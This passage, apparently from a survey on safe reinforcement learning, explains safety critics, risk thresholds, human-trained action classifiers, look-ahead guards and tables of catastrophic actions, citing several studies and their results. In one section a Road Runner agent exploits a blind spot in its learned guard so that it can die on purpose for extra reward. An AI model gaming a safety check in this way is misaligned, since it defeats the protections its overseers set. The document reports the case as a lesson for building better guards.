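The guard compares each score with a *risk threshold* and blocks the actions above it. A threshold of 0.3 sounds like a 30 per cent chance of failure, but the discount changes its meaning. The table gives the score of an action after which failure is certain:

| Steps until the failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
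| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the guard blocks an action that leads to certain failure in ten steps but allows one that leads to certain failure in twelve. The score rises as failure approaches, so the guard intervenes one step later. This delay is harmless if the agent can still change course, but if the state is already irrecoverable, the guard intervenes too late to prevent the failure.

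In a maze task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.15. With these settings, a guard would let the cart accelerate six cells from the wall, because the score is 0.5³, or 0.125, which is below the threshold. At the next step, the cart is three cells from the wall at speed 3. Braking now scores 0.25, so the guard intervenes, but it is too late to prevent the crash. These settings suit only a system that can stop almost immediately.

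Randomness makes the score even harder to interpret. A score of 0.35 can mean certain failure in ten steps, or a 39 per cent chance of failure at the next step and no risk after that. Small risks that recur at every step barely raise the score. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. With that discount, a robot with a 4.8 per cent chance of falling at every step scores only 0.1, yet it would fall within 20 steps in 62 per cent of runs.

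The score discounts future failures so that it can distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. With γ = 1, it would be the probability of failing at some point in the run. A half-trained agent eventually fails from almost anywhere, so nearly every action would score close to 1. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this happen when they plotted their critics' scores for several navigation tasks. As they raised γ, high scores spread further out from the obstacles, until safe and unsafe states were difficult to tell apart.

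The designer therefore has to find a discount and a threshold that work together, mostly by trial and error. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both before the agent started its real task, because tuning them on that task would have been unsafe.

### Pre-training where failures are tolerable

A critic has to be trained on failures before it can protect anyone, so Srinivasan and colleagues split training into two phases in their method, SQRL ("safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning"). In *pre-training*, the agent practices an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or in a laboratory where the robot moves slowly and a person stands by. The agent then learns the real task during *fine-tuning*, with the pre-trained critic as a guard.

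During fine-tuning, the software draws several actions from the task policy at each step. It discards those above the threshold and picks among the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the task policy. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the run. The training objective also penalises risky proposals, so that the task policy gradually needs less correction.

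In pre-training, the software chooses actions that score just below the threshold, because these teach the critic the most about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

The critic can also give a safe action a high danger score because of what the agent does later. Shields avoid this problem by assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action, whereas the critic averages over what the agent actually does. For example, when the cart is at four cells and a speed of 2, coasting and braking are both safe. But if the cart picks all its later actions at random, it will eventually hit the wall. With γ = 0.9, coasting then scores 0.76 and braking scores 0.59, so a guard with a threshold of 0.3 would block every action. If the cart instead brakes in time from then on, both actions score 0.

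Logs from early training are full of such random behaviour, and a critic that learned from all of them would be far too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on recent runs in which the critic already filters the actions. In those runs, more cautious actions tend to follow a cautious one, so the critic correctly gives the first one a low score. When their code computes the target y, however, it draws the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic wrongly rejected most of the safe actions.

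The researchers tested SQRL in three simulated settings. In a flat world with random disturbances, the shortest path to the goal crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. Minitaur, a four-legged robot, learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4 or, in a variant, cope with 25 per cent more friction under its feet. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it, and turn it further in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

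They compared SQRL with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism, and with four safer methods. The first was Constrained Policy Optimization, the second optimised performance in bad outcomes instead of average performance, the third used several networks to estimate the return cautiously, and the fourth subtracted the estimated risk from the reward. Every method went through the same two phases.

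During fine-tuning with SQRL, the agent in the lava world fell 1 per cent of the time. Minitaur fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with soft actor-critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, although soft actor-critic was better at turning it. Changing the threshold also worked as intended, since the agent in the lava world took the long way round the pits at 0.05 and risked the bridge at 0.2.

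These figures exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted 50,000 steps in the lava world, 500,000 for Minitaur and a million for the hand. Those failures do no physical damage in simulation, but a robot pre-trained on real hardware would need protection from falls and a good supply of spare parts.

### A second policy for getting out of trouble

SQRL trains a single policy both to earn reward and to keep the critic's risk score low. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each goal. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and a fallback policy, which they call the *recovery policy*, learns only to lower the risk score. At each step, the agent takes the task policy's proposed action if its risk score is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. The section on task performance explains how the training code must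 record overruled actions.

The recovery policy has two versions. The simpler, model-free version trains a network to pick the action with the lowest risk score. The model-based version also learns to predict what happens next, and searches for a sequence of 5 to 15 actions with the lowest total risk score.

Recovery RL replaces SQRL's pre-training task with a set of recorded accidents. For the navigation tasks, the researchers put the agent in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For tasks with blocks, a simple controller moved a gripper towards the target block and added random jolts when it got close, to make toppling likely. The recordings don't have to show how to do the task. The critic and the recovery policy learn from them before the agent's first run and keep learning afterwards.

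The table lists the six simulated tasks and one on a physical robot. The last column shows how far ahead the guard can block a failure that is certain to happen, calculated from each task's discount and threshold. These values are for the model-based version, except for the physical robot, which used the model-free one.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Most distant failure blocked |
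|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 2 steps |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 5 steps |
| Lifting one block out of a group | 20,000 | 363 | 6 steps |
| The same, with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 | 8 steps |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 5 steps |

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five safe methods: SQRL, a Lagrangian method, a variant of it whose penalty weight shrinks over time, a fixed penalty for violations, and a method that subtracts the critic's score from the reward. All used the same underlying learning algorithm, and all the safe methods except the fixed penalty also used a critic that had learned from the same accidents. The comparison therefore mostly tests how the methods use a risk score rather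 than how they learn it.

To rank the methods, the researchers divided successes by violations:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Both totals run from the start of training on the task, and adding 1 avoids division by zero. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, while one with 99 successes and 49 violations scores 2, so the first counts as five times as efficient. On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot.

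Extra successes also raise the score, so a factor of 20 does not mean one twentieth of the accidents. The score is also very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 99 successes scores 100 if it has no violations and 50 if it has one. Still, the gains seem to come mainly from safety, because the other methods often completed about as many tasks with many more violations. The results were weaker in the block tasks, where only the model-based version clearly beat the other methods, and with the moving arm in the way, where Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best other method.

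There is less evidence from hardware. The researchers ran each method three times on a physical robot, and they compared Recovery RL only with the unconstrained learner and the Lagrangian method. The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Using only camera images, it had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

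The researchers also checked which policy was in control when violations happened, to find out which part of the guard had failed. When the agent had to lift one block out of a group, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95 per cent of violations, so either the critic had flagged the danger too late or the recovery policy had failed to get away from it. On the surgical robot, the task policy was in control during every collision, so the critic had missed the danger altogether.

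Such a guard may need only a few recorded accidents to learn from. In the block task, Recovery RL did much worse without training on recorded accidents, but it still did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If the smaller dataset had the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18 of them.

A later study also found that training the critic beforehand helped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a guard for agents that choose among options, which are routines lasting several steps. On a simulated map, the agent had to stay out of a military zone and away from a school during school hours. It committed almost no violations when the critic was trained in advance. When the critic was trained during the agent's training instead, the agent still committed 87 and 83 per cent fewer violations than the two unshielded methods that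 reliably solved the task.

### Teaching the critic to exaggerate

A critic does more harm by underrating danger than by overrating it. When it overrates the danger of an action, the guard blocks the action and the agent loses a little reward, but an underestimate may let the agent take a hazardous action. A task policy trained to maximise reward makes this more likely, because it tends to choose the risky, high-reward actions that the critic has wrongly cleared. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the same bias in choosing between whole policies, because picking the most ambitious one that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

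A simple precaution is to train two critics and always believe the more pessimistic one, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, go further and train the critic to exaggerate. They add a term to the usual training loss:

½ · (squared error) + α · (average score of recorded actions − average score of the current policy's actions)

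Training minimizes this total, so the new term lowers the scores of actions in the log and raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in both. Scores end up higher for actions that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried, where the critic has the least data.

The threshold in this method adjusts itself to recent accidents:

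ε = (1 − γ)(χ − average failures per run in the last round)

The designer chooses χ, the acceptable chance of failure per run, which was 3 per cent in the main experiments. With γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, the threshold for an action's score is 0.0003. If more than 3 per cent of recent runs failed, the threshold drops below zero and no action can pass. The software then draws 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest score.

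Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point-like agent and a car each had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The agents received a signal when they failed, but no accident records or list of dangerous states. Averaged over four training runs, failure rates were up to 50 per cent lower than with earlier methods, one of which used a critic made of 20 networks, and rewards were similar or better.

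The agent still has to learn this kind of caution from failures. Even when the researchers set the acceptable chance of failure to zero, the agent failed quite a few times at the start, which they attributed to large errors in the critic early in training. The failure rate usually dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 runs.

### What the guarantees assume

Two of these papers also offer proofs, while Thananjeyan and colleagues list formal guarantees as future work. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted risk below the threshold. Their proof relies on four assumptions, which they say apply only to the analysis and not to the experiments.

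The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right about every state and action in its training data, and that pre-training has covered everything the agent will meet later. But a robot that has only walked at 0.3 metres per second needs fine-tuning to walk at 0.4 because it has little experience of that speed. The proof also assumes that any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. The default threshold is 0.1, so the proof does not cover an action with a 1 per cent chance of immediate failure, such as a slip.

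Finally, every non-failure state must have an action that can lead to another non-failure state. Even the toy cart violates this condition when it is one cell from the wall at speed 2.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the amount by which the critic exaggerates on average. The last term is the worst-case margin from Constrained Policy Optimization. To keep the chance of failure below χ, the exaggeration has to outweigh it.

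The researchers cannot know ε_C before an update, so they assume its largest possible value, which is 2. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the critic would then have to exaggerate by about 28 on average, even though its scale stops at 1. The true ε_C may be much smaller. If it were below 0.036, an exaggeration of 0.5 would be enough, but the algorithm cannot confirm this before it acts. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. That is also when an agent most needs a guard, so the case for both methods rests on the experiments.

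### Telling safe from unfamiliar

A low danger score can mean that many similar actions have ended well, or that the critic's training data included nothing similar. Researchers have recently focused much of their effort on distinguishing these two cases.

One approach is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest risk estimate in the ensemble, so that one network's low estimate is not enough for a dangerous action to be allowed. The paper calls this a heuristic because all the networks can underestimate the risk at once. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a safety policy with two ensembles, one of which estimates a reachability value like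 the one in the previous section.

The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) drops the discount and estimates the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, which makes its score easier to interpret. The estimate is deliberately biased towards caution. The method also stores safe and unsafe experience separately and trains the critic on both. Otherwise, as the agent improves and failures become rare, the critic would train almost entirely on safe examples and lose its ability to recognise danger.

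*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, gives a guarantee about the threshold even if the critic is inaccurate. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 action sequences that each ended in a spilled bottle, and the critic has given each a danger score. The engineers set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the next dangerous sequence comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this method to decide when a fallback controller should take over from a robot's usual policy.

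The guarantee depends on new mistakes coming from the same source as the recorded ones. But the task policy keeps changing during training, so its next mistake may look nothing like them. A poor critic can also meet the guarantee by constantly raising false alarms.

*Conformal Policy Control* allows the policy to change. It starts from a policy with an acceptable safety record and limits how much more likely the new policy may be to choose any given action. For instance, if the old policy fails in 1 per cent of runs and no run becomes more than twice as likely under the new one, the new policy fails in at most 2 per cent. The method uses the old policy's data to set the limit for the level of risk the user accepts. The drawback is that the agent cannot behave very differently from the old policy.

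The most thorough test of an uncertainty-aware critic as a working guard comes from Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*. Their network returns four numbers for each action. One is the estimated risk, on a transformed scale. The other three, ν, α and β, describe the evidence behind the estimate, and together they give its uncertainty:

uncertainty = β / (ν · (α − 1))

Here ν measures how much evidence there is for the estimate, while α and β describe how widely the observed risks vary. With α = 3 and β = 2, for example, the uncertainty is 1 when ν is 1 and falls to 0.1 when ν is 10. Training penalises the network for assigning a lot of evidence to an estimate that turns out to be wrong. The guard hands control to a recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its limit. Shithil and Liu set both limits before training, using 50 recorded successes and 50 recorded failures.

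They tested the guard on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three and placing a nut on a peg. In a third task, a physical robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. For comparison, they gave a critic like the one in SQRL the same recovery policy, so that only the critics differed. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per training run, which lasted three hours on the physical robot.

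| Task | No guard | SQRL-style critic | SEVI, risk only | SEVI, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 270 | 220 | 234 | 154 |
| Nut | 450 | 358 | 360 | 310 |
| USB connector | 56 | 35 | 32 | 15 |

Without the uncertainty check, the new critic was no better than the older kind. Nearly all the improvement came from intervening when the critic's predictions were uncertain. These interventions did not make the agents perform worse. On the USB task, the final policy succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent for the SQRL-style critic and 71 per cent without a guard.

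SEVI's uncertainty estimates were also better calibrated than an ensemble's. *Calibration error* is the average gap between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. On the USB task, this error was 0.07 for SEVI and 0.38 for the ensemble, which also took about three times as long to compute. Shithil and Liu did not test the ensemble as a guard during training, so it is unclear how many unsafe events it would have prevented.

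SEVI offers no formal guarantee, and its critic is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. On the USB task, it detected 82 per cent of unsafe runs under familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The method also requires a lot of human work. Before the robot could train, people had to steer it out of near-failures by remote control to provide examples for the recovery policy, 200 times for the USB task alone.

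## Can a person teach the guard what to block?

A safety critic learns from failures, so the agent must be allowed to fail. A person who watches the agent can instead stop each dangerous action just before it takes effect, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. The person has to recognise danger in time, but doesn't need a model of the environment or a written rule. However, an agent may need millions of steps to learn a task, which is too many for a person to watch.

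Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Trial without Error* that the person watch only the beginning of training. A neural network classifier then learns from the person's recorded decisions to sort actions into dangerous and safe, and takes over as the guard.

### From a person to a classifier

The researchers tested the idea on three Atari games. At each step, the person saw the game screen and the action the agent proposed. If the action was dangerous, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. The software stored every screen, every action and whether the person had intervened. Two of the researchers did this for about 4.5 hours, watching every frame with the game slowed down so they could keep up. They then paused the game and trained the classifier to imitate these decisions. The classifier guarded the agent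 for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at its usual speed.

Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a violation. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote that chases it. The person could prevent any of these violations with the right action at the last moment, so they didn't have to look far ahead or play well.

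Like a safety critic, the classifier scored each proposed action, and the guard blocked those above a threshold. Suppose three dangerous actions score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.95, while three safe ones score 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would let one dangerous action through, while 0.1 would block all three but also one safe action. Saunders and colleagues wanted to miss no dangerous actions, so they accepted false alarms. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

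The guard also needed a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong, it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the guard never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so at least one action was always available.

Without oversight, the agents committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. With the person and then the classifier overseeing them, they committed none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The Pong guard also stopped every violation by agents it had not been trained on, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

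### A rewarding way to die

An earlier version of the Road Runner guard failed late in training. In this game, an agent that dies at the right moment on the first level replays part of it, and earns more points there than on the harder second level. The guard blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of the training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an unguarded agent. The agent had learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The classifier probably didn't detect the danger because that position looked different from the others on the screen.

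The agent tried actions at random, and some led to deaths that the classifier failed to block. The game rewarded those deaths, so the agent repeated them. Exploiting a gap that hardly matters when training begins can therefore become the agent's main strategy. A test on recorded frames will not reveal the gap if the recordings come from before the agent found it.

Saunders and colleagues rechecked the labels on the 20,000 frames used to train the classifier. After 20 minutes of corrections and a new round of training, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so at least part of the problem was the person's labels. Even at the lower rate, 16 million frames would include about 1,600 deaths.

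### Punished but not blocked

The researchers tested whether the guard could be removed once the agent had learned what to avoid. They trained other agents with a person blocking every violation, then ended the blocking and only penalized violations. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so a violation could never be worthwhile. These agents committed far fewer violations than agents with no oversight, but their violation rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

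There were two plausible explanations. The agent picked its actions partly at random, so it might have hit on a forbidden one by chance. Or it might have forgotten the lesson as it continued to learn. The researchers separated the two in Pong, using a guarded agent and counting the violations it attempted. They switched the randomness and the learning on and off independently:

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning? | Attempted violations per game (standard error) |
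|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the likeliest action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly at random | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the likeliest action | No | 0 (0) |

The main cause of the attempts seems to be forgetting rather than chance. With the randomness removed, attempts became more frequent while the agent was still learning, and rarer only when learning stopped. Once an agent avoids a danger, its recent experience contains hardly any penalties, so updates from ordinary play can gradually overwrite what it learned. Long after this agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

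An agent that is punished but not blocked may therefore need another accident from time to time to relearn what to avoid. Saunders and colleagues leave the classifier in place permanently so it can block the action each time the agent forgets. Ending the agent's training would also prevent these repeat accidents, but the agent could then no longer improve.

### The cost of watching

The researchers estimate the person's time with a simple formula:

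C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per dangerous observation, and N is the number of dangerous examples the classifier needs. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

ρ was low because the person watched an agent that had just started learning. A more competent agent attempts fewer violations, so collecting enough examples to train the guard takes longer. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent attempted a violation only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent at that stage, collecting 120 examples to teach the classifier to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would have taken about 110 days without a break.

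Some dangers also appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges. Saunders and colleagues thought the agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch continuously for two and a half years.

Even in Space Invaders, the agent soon learned to stay left of the leftmost barrier, where it couldn't shoot any barrier. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours to collect examples at the other barriers. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, which lowered ρ. This shortcut works only if the designer already knows where the danger is and can safely start the agent there.

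### Adding foresight to human labels

A classifier that evaluates one action at a time also intervenes too late when the agent must start avoiding a danger several steps in advance, such as a crash after the cart accelerates six cells from the wall. In *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a person labels only the accident itself, such as contact with an obstacle, and a learned model of the environment predicts which actions lead to it.

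Before each real step, their guard simulates what the task policy would do for up to ten more steps. Four models of the environment each predict a path, and four classifiers, all trained on the person's labels, score every step of each path. The guard averages these scores at each step, and if the highest average exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and searches for a safer sequence of actions.

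In one simulated task, a puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. It could move up to 0.025 units per step but change its speed by only 0.002, so it needed about 13 steps to stop. In another version, it could stop in one step. The researchers compared their guard with the scheme from *Trial without Error*, using the same classifiers and planner for both. The older scheme worked when the puck could stop in one step, but it failed to prevent many violations with the slow-braking puck and in three other tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged robot. The new guard came close to zero violations in both puck tasks and did better than the older scheme in the other three. The methods also differed in their penalties and exploration, but the pattern across tasks suggests that looking ahead made the main difference.

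Xu and colleagues also saw signs of forgetting. An unguarded agent kept committing violations even after its performance had levelled off. To counter this, they store safe and unsafe experience separately, as one of the methods in the previous section does, and train on equal amounts of each.

The person needed about 0.1 seconds to judge whether the agent was touching an obstacle, compared with 0.8 seconds in Pong. Labelling took about three hours for the puck and arm tasks and about five for the four-legged robot. The researchers also reduced ρ on purpose by starting some runs next to the obstacle and hiding the penalty from the agent, so that it would not learn to stay away too soon. On a physical robot, both measures would create more dangerous moments for the person to catch.

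The guard's threshold was 0.96 in the puck and arm tasks and 0.99 for the four-legged robot. If one of the four models wrongly predicts a safe path, the average can hardly exceed 0.75, so the guard doesn't intervene. This is the opposite of the cautious rule that uses the most pessimistic network's prediction. The designer also has to choose how far ahead the guard predicts, which requires some knowledge of how quickly the system can stop.

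### Judging accidents that never happened

A person can label dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk if the behaviour is simulated. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It trains a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action, and uses it to generate hypothetical behaviour for the user to rate. The first tests used two simple two-dimensional environments, with a program in place of the user.

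In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried this with real people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to avoid the edge. Their 160 hours of play trained the world model. One contractor then spent ten hours rating 700 short imagined clips. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve over time that rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge. These ratings trained a second network, the reward model, to rate any image. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. For the other 200, the software searched for actions that the reward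 model rated especially high or low, because these were likely to expose its mistakes. The agent then used both networks to plan its actions in the real arena.

Over all of training, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. All of its training falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. It did then eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and repeated the procedure, the final agent was about as safe, because ratings of clips near the edge were enough to keep it away.

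In another version, the distance between two blocks in the arena determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the run even though it ate no apples. The ReQueST agent, whose reward came from the contractor's ratings, was the only one that could do the task. But it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version.

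In the labour formula, ReQueST removes the wait for rare dangers, because the software can generate them. The labour shifts to the 160 hours of exploration, which must cover the environment without causing accidents. Many people can explore a simple arena safely, but few can do the same with a helicopter. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some failures give no visible warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor looks safe until it lets go.

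ReQueST has no separate guard either. The ratings train the reward model that the agent uses to choose actions, and if that model is wrong about a situation, nothing else blocks a hazardous action. Planning was also slow, taking 15 minutes on 50 machines for a run of 900 steps, or about 15 seconds of play.

### Labels from a vision-language model

A *vision-language model*, a neural network trained on images and text together, could replace the person who does the labelling. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested this with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. The images came from driving simulators, and the captions described safe driving or danger, for example "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The training software added a reward bonus for images that matched the safe captions, but it never used CLIP to block an action.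 It also used the danger scores to adjust the penalty for violations in a Lagrangian method, though this had almost no effect.

The results depended on the setting. With dense traffic and a large map, the share of test runs with severe violations (a cost more than four times the budget) fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. With light traffic and a small map, it rose from 14 to 32.7 per cent, and in an intermediate setting it hardly changed. Some of the improvement in dense traffic may have come from the cars driving less. In a racing simulator, CLIP's danger scores were, if anything, lower than usual just before a collision.

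In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) then investigated what such a score measures, using recordings of racing cars whose policies had never received the score. About 20 steps before a collision, the images began to match the safe captions less well relative to the danger captions. This drop appeared larger when the nearest hazard was far away than when it was close, and it remained almost the same when the researchers negated the safe captions. Both results cast doubt on reading the drop as an early warning.

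Nearly all the captions describe a car on a racetrack, whether the car is safe or in danger. The researchers conclude that the score falls mainly when the image stops looking like that scene, for instance when the car has turned away from the track. This can happen before a collision, so the score can give some warning. However, a guard that relied on it could miss an obstacle in an otherwise ordinary view of the track.

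They also trained new driving agents to see whether the score's response to the current image was responsible for the safety gain. In this experiment, CLIP's confidence determined the size of the bonus. The researchers replaced it with a constant for some agents, and with values recorded in a different run for others:

| Confidence used for the bonus | Runs with severe violations |
|---|---|
| None (no bonus) | 28.1% |
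| CLIP's confidence in the current image | 19.2% |
| A constant | 17.6% |
| Values from a different run | 21.0% |

The constant bonus did about as well as the real values. The experiment was too small to show that the two are equivalent, or to measure the improvement over no bonus precisely. But it shows that a fall in violations is not enough evidence that a vision-language model recognises hazards.

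*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) asks a vision-language model more specific questions. For each camera image, the model rates things such as how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is moving towards it and whether they are touching. The software takes a weighted sum of the ratings, then calibrates it against a single label for each run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. If the sum ranks a safe image as more dangerous than an unsafe one, a larger model can suggest an extra question that would tell them apart.

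The calibrated scores train a safety critic, which determines what the robot's policy learns from each state. Training improves only task performance in states where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only safety in all other states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the total penalty for violations was 57 per cent lower on average than with SafeVLA, a Lagrangian method, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. But the critic doesn't block actions, so the robot can still have accidents during training.

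## How can an agent plan around hazards using its past accidents?

If nobody can supply a model of the environment or watch the agent, a guard has to learn from past accidents. Safety critics turn recorded failures into a danger score. A guard can also store each fatal mistake and block it from happening again, or use past experience to build a simulator and test actions there first. The agent usually still has some real accidents, so these methods differ mainly in how much protection they gain from each accident.

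### A table of fatal mistakes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an agent that stores every catastrophic mistake in a table as a state-action pair. Before each step, the guard looks up the current state, sets the probability of every listed action to zero and scales up the others. Suppose the policy would brake with probability 0.2, coast with 0.3 and accelerate with 0.5. If the table lists accelerating in this state, the agent brakes with probability 0.4 and coasts with 0.6. If the table lists every action for the current state, a default policy takes over. The researchers added the table to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, and named the result ShieldPPO.

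As long as every entry is correct, the table never blocks a safe action, and the agent never repeats a mistake. Further training can't erase an entry, whereas the neural network that played Pong kept forgetting what it had learned. Because the entries record danger rather than reward, they stay valid when the agent switches to another task in the same environment. Other agents can use them too. Shperberg and colleagues imagine a fleet of autonomous cars in which one car's collision would protect all the others.

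The method makes three assumptions. The first is that the environment has separate, countable states. A real cart that crashed after accelerating at the 5.98-metre position will practically never be at exactly that position again, so the record of that crash would almost never apply.

Second, the mistakes must fit in memory. If they don't, the software could delete entries for situations the agent no longer gets into. It could also store the entries in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that matches every stored entry but sometimes also matches one that was never stored. The guard would then block a few safe actions but never allow a recorded mistake.

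Third, the agent must find out which of its actions was the mistake. ShieldPPO receives this as a label with each reward, but in practice someone has to determine that label.

### Which action caused the accident?

Suppose the toy cart is six cells from the wall at speed 2 when it accelerates, then brakes twice and crashes. The mistake was accelerating, two steps before the final braking action. Forbidding that braking action would not help, because coasting or accelerating from the same state would also end in a crash.

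Shperberg and colleagues suggest two ways to find the action that made a crash unavoidable. If a simulator is available, software can go back through the run one state at a time until it reaches a state from which the agent could still have avoided the crash. The cart cannot avoid the crash with one cell left at speed 2, or with three cells left at speed 3. With six cells left at speed 2, it can still brake in time, so the software adds accelerating in that state to the table. The guard learns this from one crash, while the Q-learner in the first section needed seven.

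If accidents are rare enough, experts can investigate each one instead, as they do after aviation accidents and autonomous car crashes. Ideally, they would find a general rule, such as a minimum distance for each speed. Such a rule would also work in continuous environments and take less memory than a list of individual mistakes.

A guard without this help can still trace the cause, but it needs more crashes. Suppose it records only the last action before each crash. After three crashes, the table lists all three actions at one cell and speed 2. If the guard then treats that state as hazardous, it can also forbid the action that led there, which was braking at three cells and speed 3. Coasting and accelerating from there each cause one more crash. After five crashes in total, the guard blocks the acceleration at six cells.

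When an action leads to an accident only some of the time, say once in a hundred tries, you can't tell from a single accident whether the action was a mistake or the agent was unlucky. A table that permanently bans an action after one accident would eventually ban many actions whose risk is acceptable.

### The LavaGrid experiments

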